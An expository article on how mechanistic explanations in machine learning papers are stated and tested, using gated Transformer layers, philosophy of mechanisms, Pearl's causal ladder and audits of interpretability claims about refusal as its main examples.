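# Mechanistic explanations in AI research papers: how they are tested, and why they are often left to future work

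## What a mechanistic explanation is, and how papers postpone it

A mechanistic explanation is an account of which parts or processes produce a phenomenon, and how. In machine learning, the phenomenon is usually an experimental result, such as a new training method improving scores or a trained model showing an ability that nobody designed into it. Researchers can measure such a result without knowing what causes it. Many papers stop at the measurement, or suggest a cause and leave testing it to later research. The suggestion may well be right, but until someone tests it, readers can't distinguish it from other explanations that fit the same measurements, and engineers can't tell in which new settings the result should hold.

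One well-known case concerns the Transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. Every Transformer layer contains a feed-forward block, which takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple fixed function such as ReLU (it turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies the outcome by a second matrix:

max(xW₁, 0) W₂

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first half of this block with a gated linear unit, or GLU. A gated block multiplies x by two different matrices, applies a fixed function f to only one of the two products, and then multiplies the products together, number by number:

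(f(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

One product acts as a gate, scaling each number in the other up or down. Shazeer, a researcher at Google, tried several choices of f. A gated block has three matrices where the ordinary one has two, so he cut its width from 3,072 units to 2,048 to keep the number of parameters and the amount of computation the same. After 524,288 training steps spent filling in missing stretches of text, the ReLU baseline had a log-perplexity of 1.677 on text held back from training, where lower is better. The gated variants GEGLU and SwiGLU reached 1.633 and 1.636. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options left at each guess, and GEGLU lowered it from about 5.35 to 5.12.

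Shazeer had no reason to give for this. "We attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence," he wrote in his conclusions.

The gain held up in a later comparison of Transformer designs, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), where GEGLU again beat a standard Transformer of the same size, with a final loss of 1.807 against 1.865. SwiGLU became the usual choice in open large language models. Yet six years after Shazeer's paper, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still described the reasons for the advantage as unclear.

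### Phenomenon, mechanism, intervention

The phenomenon is the observed result that an explanation has to account for, and describing it loosely can lead researchers to look for the wrong mechanism. "Gated networks work better" could mean that they fit their training data faster or that they generalise better to new data. Lyu and colleagues compared gated and ungated versions of several image models and of the language model GPT-2 at equal training loss, and found that the gap between performance on training data and on new data was nearly the same with gates as without. Their statistical test found no significant difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. Still, on this evidence, gates hardly improve generalisation, so there is little improvement for a mechanism to explain.

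*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to an end condition. One of its examples is the synapse. A nerve cell releases molecules, which drift across a gap and bind to receptors on a second cell, changing that cell's voltage. Listing the molecules and receptors without saying what they do to each other leaves the explanation incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) defines a mechanism more loosely, as a set of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for the phenomenon. Philosophers have broadly adopted this definition. In a neural network, the parts may be weights, layers or single units, and the activities are operations like multiplying, adding and copying. During training, the activities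 also include the training algorithm's repeated small changes to the weights.

An intervention is a deliberate change, to the training or to a model's internal state, that a researcher makes to see what follows. Ablation is a common kind, in which the researcher removes or disables one part of a method or model and measures the effect. Shazeer's results include a rough ablation. Without its gate, GEGLU is an ordinary block with a function named GELU. That block scored 1.679, no better than the ReLU baseline and well behind GEGLU's 1.633, so the gain comes with the gate and not with the choice of function. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the ungated block is also wider.) Another variant keeps the multiplication but drops f. It scored 1.648, better than the 1.663 of the original GLU, which uses an S-shaped sigmoid function. That counts against the natural idea that a gate helps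 by opening and shutting like a valve. These comparisons locate the gain but don't explain why multiplying two products together should help.

Researchers can also intervene on activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. (The fixed function f is called the "activation function", but it is not an activation in this sense.) They can set an activation to zero or replace it with another value and see how the output changes, without retraining the model.

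### Why training gives a result, and how a model computes an answer

Some mechanistic explanations in machine learning address why a training method works or why a phenomenon appears during training. Others address how a trained model gets from an input to an output. Philosophers make a similar distinction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Wesley Salmon, between explaining an event by its causal history and explaining it by what goes on inside the thing involved. For example, a balloon expands because somebody heated it, but also because the molecules inside it move faster and strike the skin harder.

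One question about gated networks is why they reach a lower loss in the same number of training steps. To test an answer, researchers have to train again with the suspected cause changed. Another question is what the gates do when a trained model fills in a particular missing word. Researchers can investigate this by working on the activations of that one model.

Explaining what a trained model does may not explain why its training method worked. Suppose a paper showed that the gates in a trained model block information from irrelevant words. That would tell us what the network learned to do. But an ungated network might do the same job with other parts, and then the gated network's faster training would still be unexplained. A paper that finds a structure in a finished model and offers it as the reason the training method worked needs evidence for that link.

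### How something could work, and how it does

Machamer and colleagues distinguished descriptions of how a thing possibly works, how it plausibly works and how it actually works. Their best illustration is a mistaken account of how cells build proteins. In 1954 molecular biologists knew that cells string amino acids together in a definite order, but didn't know what set the order. The physicist George Gamow proposed that amino acids fit into holes in the DNA helix. James Watson moved the holes to RNA, a related molecule, because biochemists had evidence that proteins form there. In Watson's version, the sequence of the RNA determined the shapes of the holes, each amino acid dropped into the hole that fit it, and neighbouring amino acids then bonded together. This account specified the parts and what each did, and it agreed with the evidence of the day, but it was wrong. Most of the cell's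 RNA turned out to have very similar sequences from species to species, too similar to provide differently shaped holes for such different proteins. Machamer and colleagues point out that the account still made protein synthesis intelligible. A reader's sense of having understood an explanation is therefore not evidence that it is correct.

Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, developed the distinction between how-possibly and how-actually models. A how-possibly model is a conjecture about parts and activities that would produce the phenomenon if they existed, while a how-actually model describes the ones that do produce it. Craver also warned about filler terms such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which can stand in for a step nobody understands. They are harmless as acknowledged placeholders, but give an illusion of understanding once people forget that they are placeholders.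 All three words are common in papers about neural networks.

Craver and Weiskopf disagree about what separates how-possibly models from how-actually models. Craver requires a how-actually model to be true, or true enough. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, starts from Craver's 2007 book, which describes how-possibly models as "loosely constrained conjectures". He argues that the difference is one of evidence, because any of several conjectures might happen to be accurate, so accuracy can't distinguish them from the confirmed account. Weiskopf's version is more useful to someone reading a research paper, because the evidence is the part they can inspect. It also separates evidence from detail, since a very detailed explanation can have no support at all. According to *Mechanisms and Model-Based fMRI*, support makes a model more how-actually, while filling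 in missing detail makes a sketch more complete.

Craver uses the nerve impulse to work out what evidence moves an account from "possibly" to "actually". In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that reproduced the electrical behaviour of a squid's nerve fibre very accurately. One term, m³h, can be read physically as saying that sodium can flow only when three particles in the cell membrane have moved into place (each with probability m) and a blocking particle is absent (with probability h). Hodgkin and Huxley had this picture in mind, but warned readers that the good fit was not enough reason to believe it, because quite different equations would probably have predicted the data equally well. For years afterwards, the idea that ions pass through channels in the membrane was likewise considered possible but not established. At the Biophysical Society's annual meetings between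 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would stand up and ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications.

Several kinds of evidence made channels an accepted mechanism. Researchers detected them by independent methods: purifying the proteins, sequencing them, recording from single channels and altering them by mutation. They could use the channels to change other things, such as the voltage across the membrane. They could also show that the channels mattered to the impulse by blocking them and seeing the impulse change, then stimulating the cell and seeing the channels respond. The account had to explain more than the ordinary impulse, including why a toxin that blocks sodium channels abolishes the impulse, how the impulse changes with the amount of sodium outside the cell, and why a tiny movement of charge, of no apparent use to the nerve,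 accompanies the opening of a channel. Two conjectures that both produce a normal impulse can give different answers to questions like these.

Most of this rests on a requirement that Craver takes from James Woodward and Judea Pearl's work on causation. If X acts on Y in the mechanism, it should be possible to change Y by changing X. A rooster's crowing predicts the sunrise very well, but it doesn't meet this requirement, because making the rooster crow earlier doesn't make the sun rise earlier.

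By these standards, the newest explanation of gated networks is plausible but still some way from established. Lyu and colleagues worked with the neural tangent kernel, a matrix K whose entry for each pair of training examples measures how much a training step on one shifts the network's output on the other. The condition number of K, κ, is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. When κ is large, training fits some patterns quickly and others very slowly, and in the worst case the loss shrinks only by a factor of (1 − 1/κ) at each step. Lyu and colleagues derived that a gate multiplies each entry of K by roughly xᵢ·xⱼ/d, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two examples and d is the number of input dimensions. This weakens the entries that link dissimilar examples. For n random inputs, κ then grows like n/d² with the gate, compared with n/d without it. The proposed explanation is therefore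 that the gate reduces interference between examples, which lowers κ and speeds up training.

The derivation covers very wide networks with two layers. Lyu and colleagues also measured κ in an image Transformer and in GPT-2, and found it lower with gates. This is encouraging, but gates could lower κ and also speed up training in some other way. A more direct test would give an ungated network the same κ by other means and see whether the advantage of gating disappears. The theory also predicts that, under certain conditions, the ungated network learns faster at the start and the gated one overtakes it later, and their two-layer networks behaved this way. In Shazeer's full-sized Transformers, the gated models were already ahead at the earliest point he reported, 65,536 steps in, with GEGLU scoring 1.942 against 1.997 without gating (lower is better). This neither supports nor refutes the theory,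 because the crossing may come sooner and Shazeer used a different training algorithm. Lyu and colleagues leave the behaviour of gating in broader regimes to future work.

### How papers put the explanation off

A postponed explanation is one that a paper suggests or calls for but leaves for later research to test. Papers postpone explanations in three ways, which affect readers quite differently.

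Some papers offer no explanation, and Shazeer's joke is an example. Nobody could mistake the joke for a finding, but it gives the next researcher no lead to follow.

Other papers offer a guess at the mechanism and make clear that their results don't establish it, as Hodgkin and Huxley did with their particles. This helps later researchers by giving them a specific claim to try to disprove.

In the remaining form, a paper states a guess about the mechanism as fact and leaves the test for later. According to the abstract, the method works "by" doing something or "because of" something, but the experiments show only that it works, and a line near the end calls for further study of the mechanism, which no one is obliged to do. Someone who reads only the abstract will believe the paper found a cause.

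In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) listed this last habit first among four complaints about their field. They thought speculation was a good way to share intuitions that aren't yet ready for a rigorous test. But they objected to speculation "in the guise of explanations", which readers take as authoritative because it appears in a scientific paper by presumed experts. Their main example is the original account of batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training. Its inventors said it helped by reducing "internal covariate shift", a change in the distribution of activations as training goes on, but they didn't say how to measure this change, which made the claim hard to disprove. Later authors repeated it anyway, and Lipton and Steinhardt quote one paper that calls it "well-known" that this shift makes deep networks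 hard to train.

They included their own work in this criticism. Steinhardt had written in an earlier paper that high dimensionality and many irrelevant features give an attacker more room to construct attacks, but had run no experiment on the effect of dimensionality. In another, he had explained results by a lack of "coverage", which he never defined. They explain that the intuitions were material to the work and that they were "reticent to label a core part of our argument as speculative". If that is typical, researchers are most likely to leave a guess unlabelled when their paper depends on it most.

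Lipton and Steinhardt contrast this with the paper that introduced dropout, a method that switches off randomly chosen units during training. The paper includes a long, speculative comparison between dropout and sexual reproduction, but it is confined to a section headed "Motivation", so readers who reject the analogy can skip it without missing any results. Lipton and Steinhardt also praise a guide to training neural networks in which Yoshua Bengio told readers that his recommendations should be challenged and that many lacked formal validation. Neither paper needed an extra experiment to make these limits clear.

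Lipton and Steinhardt chose their examples by hand, preferring their own papers and those of established researchers to spare junior ones, and they acknowledge that they are only speculating that the problem is growing. Measuring how common it is requires audits of larger samples, which other researchers have made. Lipton and Steinhardt also report objections from readers of their drafts. One is that a fast, untidy literature may make more progress than a slow, clean one. The 2012 paper that set off the boom in deep learning for images combined several techniques without ablations, and some later proved unnecessary, but the experiments were so expensive that waiting for ablations was perhaps not worthwhile. Readers also objected that strict standards might keep out original ideas, which tend to be speculative, and that the people who build new systems need not be the ones who explain why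 they work. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that these objections have some merit, but answer that meeting the standard often takes only a few more days of experiments and more careful writing. Because the objections concern the expense of experiments, they can justify leaving an explanation untested, but not hiding that it is untested.

### Explanations that come after the results

An untested explanation often looks better supported than it is because it fits the paper's results. Whether that fit is evidence for the explanation depends on how the researchers arrived at it. In 1998 the social psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known", for one way of doing so. A researcher thinks of a hypothesis to explain results they have already seen, then writes the paper as though the hypothesis had come first and the experiment had confirmed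 it.

It would be easy to invent a mechanistic explanation for Shazeer's results after the fact. He tested his models on a range of language tasks, one of which asks what a pronoun refers to. The ReLU baseline got 77.9% of these questions right. The two best scores, 87.5% and 86.5%, went to GLU and SwiGLU, the two gated variants whose functions are built on the sigmoid. One could say that a sigmoid can close almost completely, so these gates let the network shut out the wrong candidate for the pronoun. This explanation sounds reasonable and names a part and an activity, but it matches the data because someone derived it from them. If the variant with no function in its gate had scored highest, the explanation would have been that letting information through unhindered helps. Shazeer didn't try to explain the scores this way. He called them noisy, with good reason, since he fine-tuned each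 model once and reported the best checkpoint for each task.

A little probability shows what the trouble is. A result supports an explanation to the extent that the result was more likely if the explanation is true than if it is false:

odds after = odds before × P(result, if true) / P(result, if false)

Suppose the sigmoid story starts with a 1 in 10 chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 9. If its author would have found a story to fit any set of scores, a good fit was certain whether or not this story is true. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the chance stays at 1 in 10. Now suppose the author had used the story to predict the result of a new experiment, and that the prediction would nearly always succeed if the story were true but only a fifth of the time if it were false. Success would multiply the odds by about five, to 5 to 9. That would raise the chance to roughly 36%, which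 is still less than even.

An explanation can be well supported even if the result it explains was already known. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for it. Physicists rightly took this as strong evidence, because the theory gave the correct figure and Einstein could not have adjusted it to give a different one. Explanations in machine learning papers are rarely so constrained. Most are a sentence or two of ordinary language that could have fit several different tables of results. Authors can still reasonably offer an explanation they thought of late if they say so, because readers then know to treat it as a guess. HARKing hides this, so readers can't tell from the finished paper whether the explanation held up in an experiment that could have contradicted it or was written to fit results the authors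 already had.

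## Comparing what a paper claims with what its evidence supports

A finished paper seldom shows when its authors thought of an explanation. It does show how they worded it and which experiments they ran, so a reader can compare the two. The comparison takes five steps:

1. Copy out, word for word, every sentence that says why or how something happens. Include explanations that take up only a clause, such as "by reducing noise".
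2. Note the verb, and separately any hedge, such as "may" or "suggests".
3. Name the experiment behind the sentence, and the models and data it covered.
4. Place the sentence and the experiment on the causal ladder, Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions into three levels.
5. Record the gap. If the sentence sits higher than the experiment, the authors need a stronger experiment or a weaker verb.

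In the third step, checking the experiment itself is safer than relying on the paper's summary of it. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that write and check research papers. People who checked five finished AI-written papers by hand found that the numbers were almost always right. The remaining errors were claims about more methods or settings than the study had covered. The system's automatic auditor missed these errors because it compared the sentences with a list of claims that were too broad in the same way.

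### The three rungs

The bottom rung of the ladder is association, or whether A and B go together. The middle rung is intervention, or whether changing A changes B. The top rung is the counterfactual, or whether B would have been different in a particular case if A had been different. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. Their main example is refusal, where a language model declines to answer a harmful request.

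To study refusal by association, researchers run the model on many prompts, note whether it refuses each one (y), and record the activations at one layer (h). They then see whether the activations help to predict refusal:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations. If the probe predicts refusals well, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not yet that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents refusal there. For example, an earlier layer might detect that a prompt mentions weapons, and this could influence both the probed activations and the refusal by separate routes. The probe would then succeed even if the model never used the information that the probe picks up from that layer.

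To intervene, researchers overwrite the activations with a value they have chosen, h̃, and let the rest of the computation run. They compare how often the model refuses with and without the change:

p(y | do(h := h̃)) against p(y)

The "do" means that the researchers set the value instead of observing it. If the refusal rate changes, they can say that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They can't say that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, since other parts of the model might have the same effect. They also can't say that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals.

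A counterfactual question concerns one run of a model. For example, after a jailbreak succeeds, researchers may want to know what change in the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt. A good answer supports a claim about that run, but it doesn't support claims about other prompts unless the researchers can also explain how the model's parts work together.

Pearl's method for answering counterfactual questions has three stages: infer the other factors that shaped the observed run, change one variable, and work out the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run with one from another, performs only the second stage. Their argument is less convincing for a neural network than it would be for a patient, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same random numbers, change a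 single activation, and see directly what the model would have produced. A doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it on the same morning. Joshi and colleagues themselves leave open the question of when patching amounts to a counterfactual test. Claims about concepts are harder to test. To say that the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, researchers need evidence that the activations they changed represent that recognition and nothing else.

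### What the verb commits the authors to

Joshi and colleagues wrote a codebook that assigns common experiments and common wording to the three rungs. Its main entries are these:

| Rung | Experiments | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Training a probe; recording which inputs activate a unit | "predicts", "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
| 2. Intervention | Patching or ablating activations; editing weights | "affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
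| 3. Counterfactual | Testing whether a part is necessary; showing that no other structure would do | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "the circuit" |

"Predicts" describes what an outside observer can do with a model's activations, and "affects" describes what happens when somebody changes them. "Encodes" suggests that the model holds the information in a form it uses, and "computes" suggests that a particular part of the model performs a particular step. A successful probe is weak evidence for either claim. Joshi and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang's finding that probes could learn even randomly assigned labels, so high accuracy may reflect what the probe has memorised.

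"The circuit" claims more than "a circuit" because it suggests that there is only one. "Stores" can also claim too much, and is easy to overlook. If researchers edit some weights and the model then answers a factual question differently, the experiment shows only that the answer depends on those weights, not that the fact was stored in them. One paper that Joshi and colleagues examined used both "stores" and the more accurate "mediates" for the same kind of evidence.

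The gap in the fifth step is then a subtraction:

gap = max(0, rung of the claim − rung of the experiment)

Suppose a paper claims that "layer 12 encodes refusal" and its evidence is a probe. The claim is on rung 3 and the evidence is on rung 1, so the gap is two rungs. If the paper had instead shown that patching layer 12 changed refusals, the gap would be one rung. With that patching evidence, there would be no gap if the paper claimed only that "patching layer 12 affects refusal on our test prompts".

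### How often the wording goes beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues tried this comparison in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. The papers came from the main machine learning and language conferences, their workshops, a journal and preprints. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, did the main coding. It read each paper in full, copied out the claims and assigned the rungs using the codebook and five papers with worked examples. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then coded the same claims separately.

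The researchers did a smaller part of the work. They defined the rungs, reviewed the reasoning in the worked examples and themselves judged the roughly 25 claims in those examples. They also set up a check of 43 claims against the 12 papers they came from. Of these claims, 84% needed no correction. Most of the mistakes were about where in a paper a claim appeared, and in two cases the coding did not record that a method included an intervention.

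Of the 186 claims, 185 had an experiment to score. The wording of 99 of these (53.5%, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%) went beyond the evidence. It was one rung too strong for 76 claims and two rungs too strong for 23. Most of the one-rung gaps came from patching experiments that authors described with words like "performs", "encodes" or "the circuit".

Claims had a gap about as often in abstracts (53.3%) as in the rest of the paper (52.9%), so the gaps don't seem to arise because abstracts are too short for qualifications. Only 51 of the claims came from outside abstracts, however, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The kind of paper seemed to matter more. An average of 64% of claims had a gap in papers about finding circuits, against 35% in papers about practical applications, though there were only seven application papers. Application papers mostly report how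 well a system performs, and have less occasion to say what a model "encodes".

### How far to trust the count

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Joshi and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly resampling the 50 papers, so it accounts for the choice of papers but not the choice of coder. When the seven models coded the same claims, the share with a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 did the main coding with search tools, human oversight and several rounds of refinement. When it worked from a single fixed prompt, it found gaps in 41.9% of claims, which is below the bottom of the interval. The seven models averaged about 51%, so "roughly half" is a fair summary, but a different coder could have made it a third or two-thirds.

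The seven models disagreed more about the rung of the claim than about the rung of the method. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.56 for claims and 0.66 for methods. They had decided beforehand that 0.6 would count as substantial agreement, so the coding of claims did not meet their threshold. All seven models agreed on whether a gap existed for only 47.8% of claims. Even where they agreed, they may have made the same mistake, since they were all trained on much of the same text.

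The 53.5% figure describes these 50 papers and isn't an estimate for the field, because Joshi and colleagues chose papers to cover the main types of interpretability method instead of sampling at random.

Under the codebook's rules, "may encode" goes on the same rung as "encodes", and the hedge only lowers the coder's recorded confidence. Joshi and colleagues chose this rule because they wanted to measure what a hurried reader might take away. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025), an analysis of 81,132 conclusions from health research abstracts, instead grouped hedged causal claims with claims of correlation, on the grounds that general readers often can't tell the two apart. It counted a causal claim in 31.0% of conclusions. Neither rule suits a reader who wants to know whether the authors presented a guess as a guess, so the procedure above records the hedge separately. The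 codebook's rule probably made little difference to the total in the pilot study, since the coder noted an explicit hedge for only three of the 99 claims with a gap. But the coding also ignores qualifications made elsewhere in a paper, so a paper with "the circuit" in its abstract and "other circuits may exist" in its discussion gets the same score as one that never mentions the possibility.

It is also hard to tell whether an author means a word literally or is using it out of habit. An author who writes "the circuit" may just mean the circuit they found, without implying that it is the only one. Joshi and colleagues therefore recalculated the rate without the 12 claims whose gap depended only on a definite article or a customary verb, and it fell to 47.0%. Usage is unsettled even in their own materials, where the codebook puts "encodes" on the top rung but a checklist for authors gives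 "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim of association. An author could follow the checklist, write "encodes" about a probe, and still have a gap of two rungs under the codebook.

A gap between claim and evidence is therefore best treated as a reason to look more closely at a sentence. Joshi and colleagues say that such a gap doesn't measure what authors meant or whether their findings are right. One paper in the pilot study described "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm that a model had learned, which was more than its method could establish. But several other groups had replicated its findings, and it had made specific predictions that could have failed.

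### Validating a result and identifying a cause

A claim can also be on the same rung as its experiment and still be wrong about the cause. Disabling a set of components to see whether refusals fall is an intervention, but more than one account of how the model refuses may predict the same fall. Identifiability is the question of whether the evidence and the stated assumptions single out one explanation. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that interpretability researchers often skip this question in their papers because they confuse it with validation.

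Validation shows that a result holds up by some measure, such as how much the output changed or how closely a proposed circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour. Identification requires a reason why that measurement points to this mechanism and not another, and the reason always depends on assumptions. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three: the circuit includes every route by which the model produces the behaviour, patching doesn't activate a route that is normally inactive, and the score measures the behaviour the researchers care about.

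To illustrate the third assumption, suppose researchers count an answer as a refusal if it opens with an apology. Disabling a component that only produces apologies would then appear to abolish refusal, even if the model still declined every harmful request without apologizing. The effect would be large and repeatable, so the result would pass validation. But the researchers would have mistaken the cause of the apologies for the cause of refusal, and repeating the experiment with the same score wouldn't reveal the mistake. To guard against such mistakes, economists customarily state near the start of a paper which assumptions its causal claims depend on. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same.

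Lin and Liu first examined how ten papers handled the assumptions behind their causal claims. The papers were chosen by hand to cover four lines of interpretability research, and a single coder judged them all. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None included an experiment that could have refuted an assumption, though three partly examined how their conclusions might change under different assumptions. Five papers offered a validation score as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two, and three distinguished them only partly. The other two distinguished them clearly, and both were written to show how such scores can mislead.

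Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers from the title, the abstract and a few details such as the year and venue. Again, neither coder recorded a section on identification assumptions in any paper. Between 19 and 26 papers substituted validation for identification, depending on whether the more lenient or the stricter coder decided each disagreement. Agreement was modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43 on substitution and only 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Like alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

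The result for the 30 papers is much weaker than it sounds because, as Lin and Liu explain in their text, the coders saw only abstracts. An abstract can't show whether a section exists in the body of a paper, and few authors would announce such a section there. Yet Lin and Liu state in one figure that none of the 30 papers contains one. By the procedure above, that statement goes beyond its evidence. The evidence about full papers comes only from ten papers and one coder. A paper can also discuss its assumptions without giving them a separate section, as six of those ten do.

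The count of substitutions is more informative, but it too depends on abstracts, where authors have little space to explain what a score assumes. On the lower count, all six papers on sparse autoencoders (tools that rewrite activations as combinations of learned features) made the substitution, compared with two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu attribute the difference to earlier papers that warned about the pitfalls of patching. That may be right, but they state it as a finding without testing it in their audit.

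### Explanations of training methods

Both audits cover papers about what happens inside trained models, so neither measures how often researchers give untested explanations of why a training method works. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured this.

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest study to a comparison of mechanistic explanations with their evidence. It used eight language models to score 10,641 claims from 872 machine learning papers between 0 and 1, according to how far each claim's wording went beyond the evidence in the same paper. Two people with doctoral-level training rated a sample of 30 claims, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the automatic scores (alpha = 0.62). The scores also changed when a claim was reworded and its evidence stayed the same. The claim was about how a model's numerical representations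 of text move towards the origin during training. A version that said "we formally prove" this scored 0.85, while one that said the observations "suggest" it is one of several processes at work scored 0.1. But *RIGOURATE* didn't count explanations separately from claims about performance, and it included only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall rating.

Work on training methods has so far offered arguments and examples. *On "Scientific Debt" in NLP* (2023) argues that new language models often combine a new training objective with more data, a larger model and better settings, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. Lipton and Steinhardt mention a case in which researchers credited a series of gains to new network designs, until Melis and colleagues showed that the gains came from more careful tuning of the training settings. These cases show that the problem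 occurs, but not how common it is.

A proper count would need a better sample than either interpretability audit had. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) shows one way to get it, for claims that shrinking a model does no noticeable harm. Its authors defined three groups of sources, listed every source within them, and fixed their rules before calculating any result. Only 16 sources were eligible, and they did not call their figures an estimate for the field. Human experts could also do the judging. *Position: The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism* (2024) collects audits of health research, including one of the 50 health studies shared most on social media in 2015. Expert reviewers judged that 34% of the academic papers used stronger causal language than their evidence supported.

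Until somebody does this for training methods, readers can still apply the procedure to one paper at a time, with a separate entry for each claim. An explanation of a training method usually makes two claims in one sentence. For example, the statement that a gate speeds up training by reducing interference between examples claims both that gates speed up training and that they do so by reducing interference. Researchers have tested the first claim by intervention, training networks with and without gates, and the results support it. For the second claim, Lyu and colleagues' measurements of the condition number reach only the bottom rung, because they changed the gate and not the condition number itself. Their mathematical derivation adds support, but the ladder doesn't rank that kind of evidence. A reader who gave the whole sentence a single score would count the evidence that gates speed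 up training as evidence of how they do it.

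## Stating an explanation so that an experiment can refute it

An experiment can refute an explanation only if the explanation rules out some possible result. The explanation therefore has to specify the phenomenon, the proposed cause, the steps between them and the settings in which it should hold. Lyu and colleagues specify all four in their account of gated networks, which is that gates speed up training by lowering the condition number.

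A testable explanation also needs at least one rival, a result that it predicts and its rivals do not (a distinguishing prediction), and a result that would refute it. One rival here is that gates speed up training in some other way. If the condition number is the cause, an ungated network adjusted to have the same condition number as a gated one should train about as fast, which the rival does not predict. The refuting result should include a threshold, such as the ungated network closing less than a quarter of the gap in training speed, so that researchers can't count a small improvement as a success.

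### From an idea to a tailored experiment

*Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) proposes that researchers start with an idea, identify its signature, and then design an experiment to look for that signature, instead of running a standard benchmark and interpreting the score. An idea is a claim about how a system behaves or why, with a stated scope, and it usually comes from a simplified setting. A signature is the pattern that should appear in a full-sized model if the idea carries over.

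One of his examples is the early training of wide networks. In theory, training an infinitely wide network leaves its neural tangent kernel (the matrix K in Lyu and colleagues' account) exactly as it was at the start. The network f then behaves like a linear function of its weights θ around their starting values θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

No real network is infinitely wide, so testing the idea requires a measurable prediction about finite networks. Early in training, a real network's predictions and loss should closely follow those of its linear version. The match should improve as the network gets wider and weaken as training changes the features the network computes. In 2019, Lee and colleagues built linear versions of several image networks and compared them with the original networks at different widths and stages of training.

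Almost any network would show part of this signature, the agreement at the very start, because any smooth function is close to a straight line over a few small steps. The effect of width is more informative, because the theory gives a reason for it. Diaz-Rodriguez therefore advises authors to say where a signature should weaken or disappear, and to include a case where it should. He also warns against predictions such as "better generalization" that don't specify a measurement.

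Diaz-Rodriguez's own hypothetical case study shows that an explanation can be refutable and still not be distinguished from its rivals. The explanation, "topic inertia", is that attention (the part of a Transformer that lets each word draw on the others) makes a language model stick more closely to the topic of its prompt as the prompt gets longer. The signature is a rise in similarity between prompt and output as prompts grow from 10 to 200 tokens, and a flat or falling trend would refute the explanation. But a longer prompt also gives the model more information about the topic, which alone could raise the similarity. Diaz-Rodriguez adds a control, a simple recurrent network without attention, which should not show the trend. However, such a network is probably also a worse language model and might lose the topic for that reason. A better control would match the Transformers in ability and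 differ only in attention.

Diaz-Rodriguez also considers the objection that researchers may unconsciously tune a tailored experiment until it confirms the explanation they prefer, which is harder to do with a shared benchmark. He replies that explicit signatures and negative controls can make tailored experiments at least as rigorous as benchmarks. That seems right if the researchers fix both before they see the results, because otherwise they can adjust the signature as easily as the experiment.

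### Mechanism cards

McCormick (2026), in *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, proposes a short form for writing all this down. He is concerned with scientists who use machine learning to find mechanisms in observational data, but his "mechanism card" would also suit the explanations that machine learning researchers give of their own results. The card has three entries:

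1. What the authors assume about the mechanism, including what stays the same when somebody intervenes and what they have excluded.
2. What they assume about the measurements, and how these relate to the thing they want to know about.
3. Which aspects of the mechanism these assumptions settle, and which other mechanisms remain possible.

McCormick considers a card incomplete unless it also names at least one falsifier, meaning a new setting, intervention, measurement or other test that would rule out the mechanism.

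McCormick illustrates the need for one with Gregor Mendel's peas. Mendel crossed round yellow peas with wrinkled green ones, then crossed the offspring with each other. Under Mendel's rule of inheritance, the next generation should contain round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas in the ratio 9:3:3:1. McCormick offers a deliberately silly rival explanation that gives the same ratio: one weighted coin makes each pea round three times in four, and another makes it yellow three times in four, whatever its parents were. Counting more peas from the same cross, even millions, could not distinguish the two explanations.

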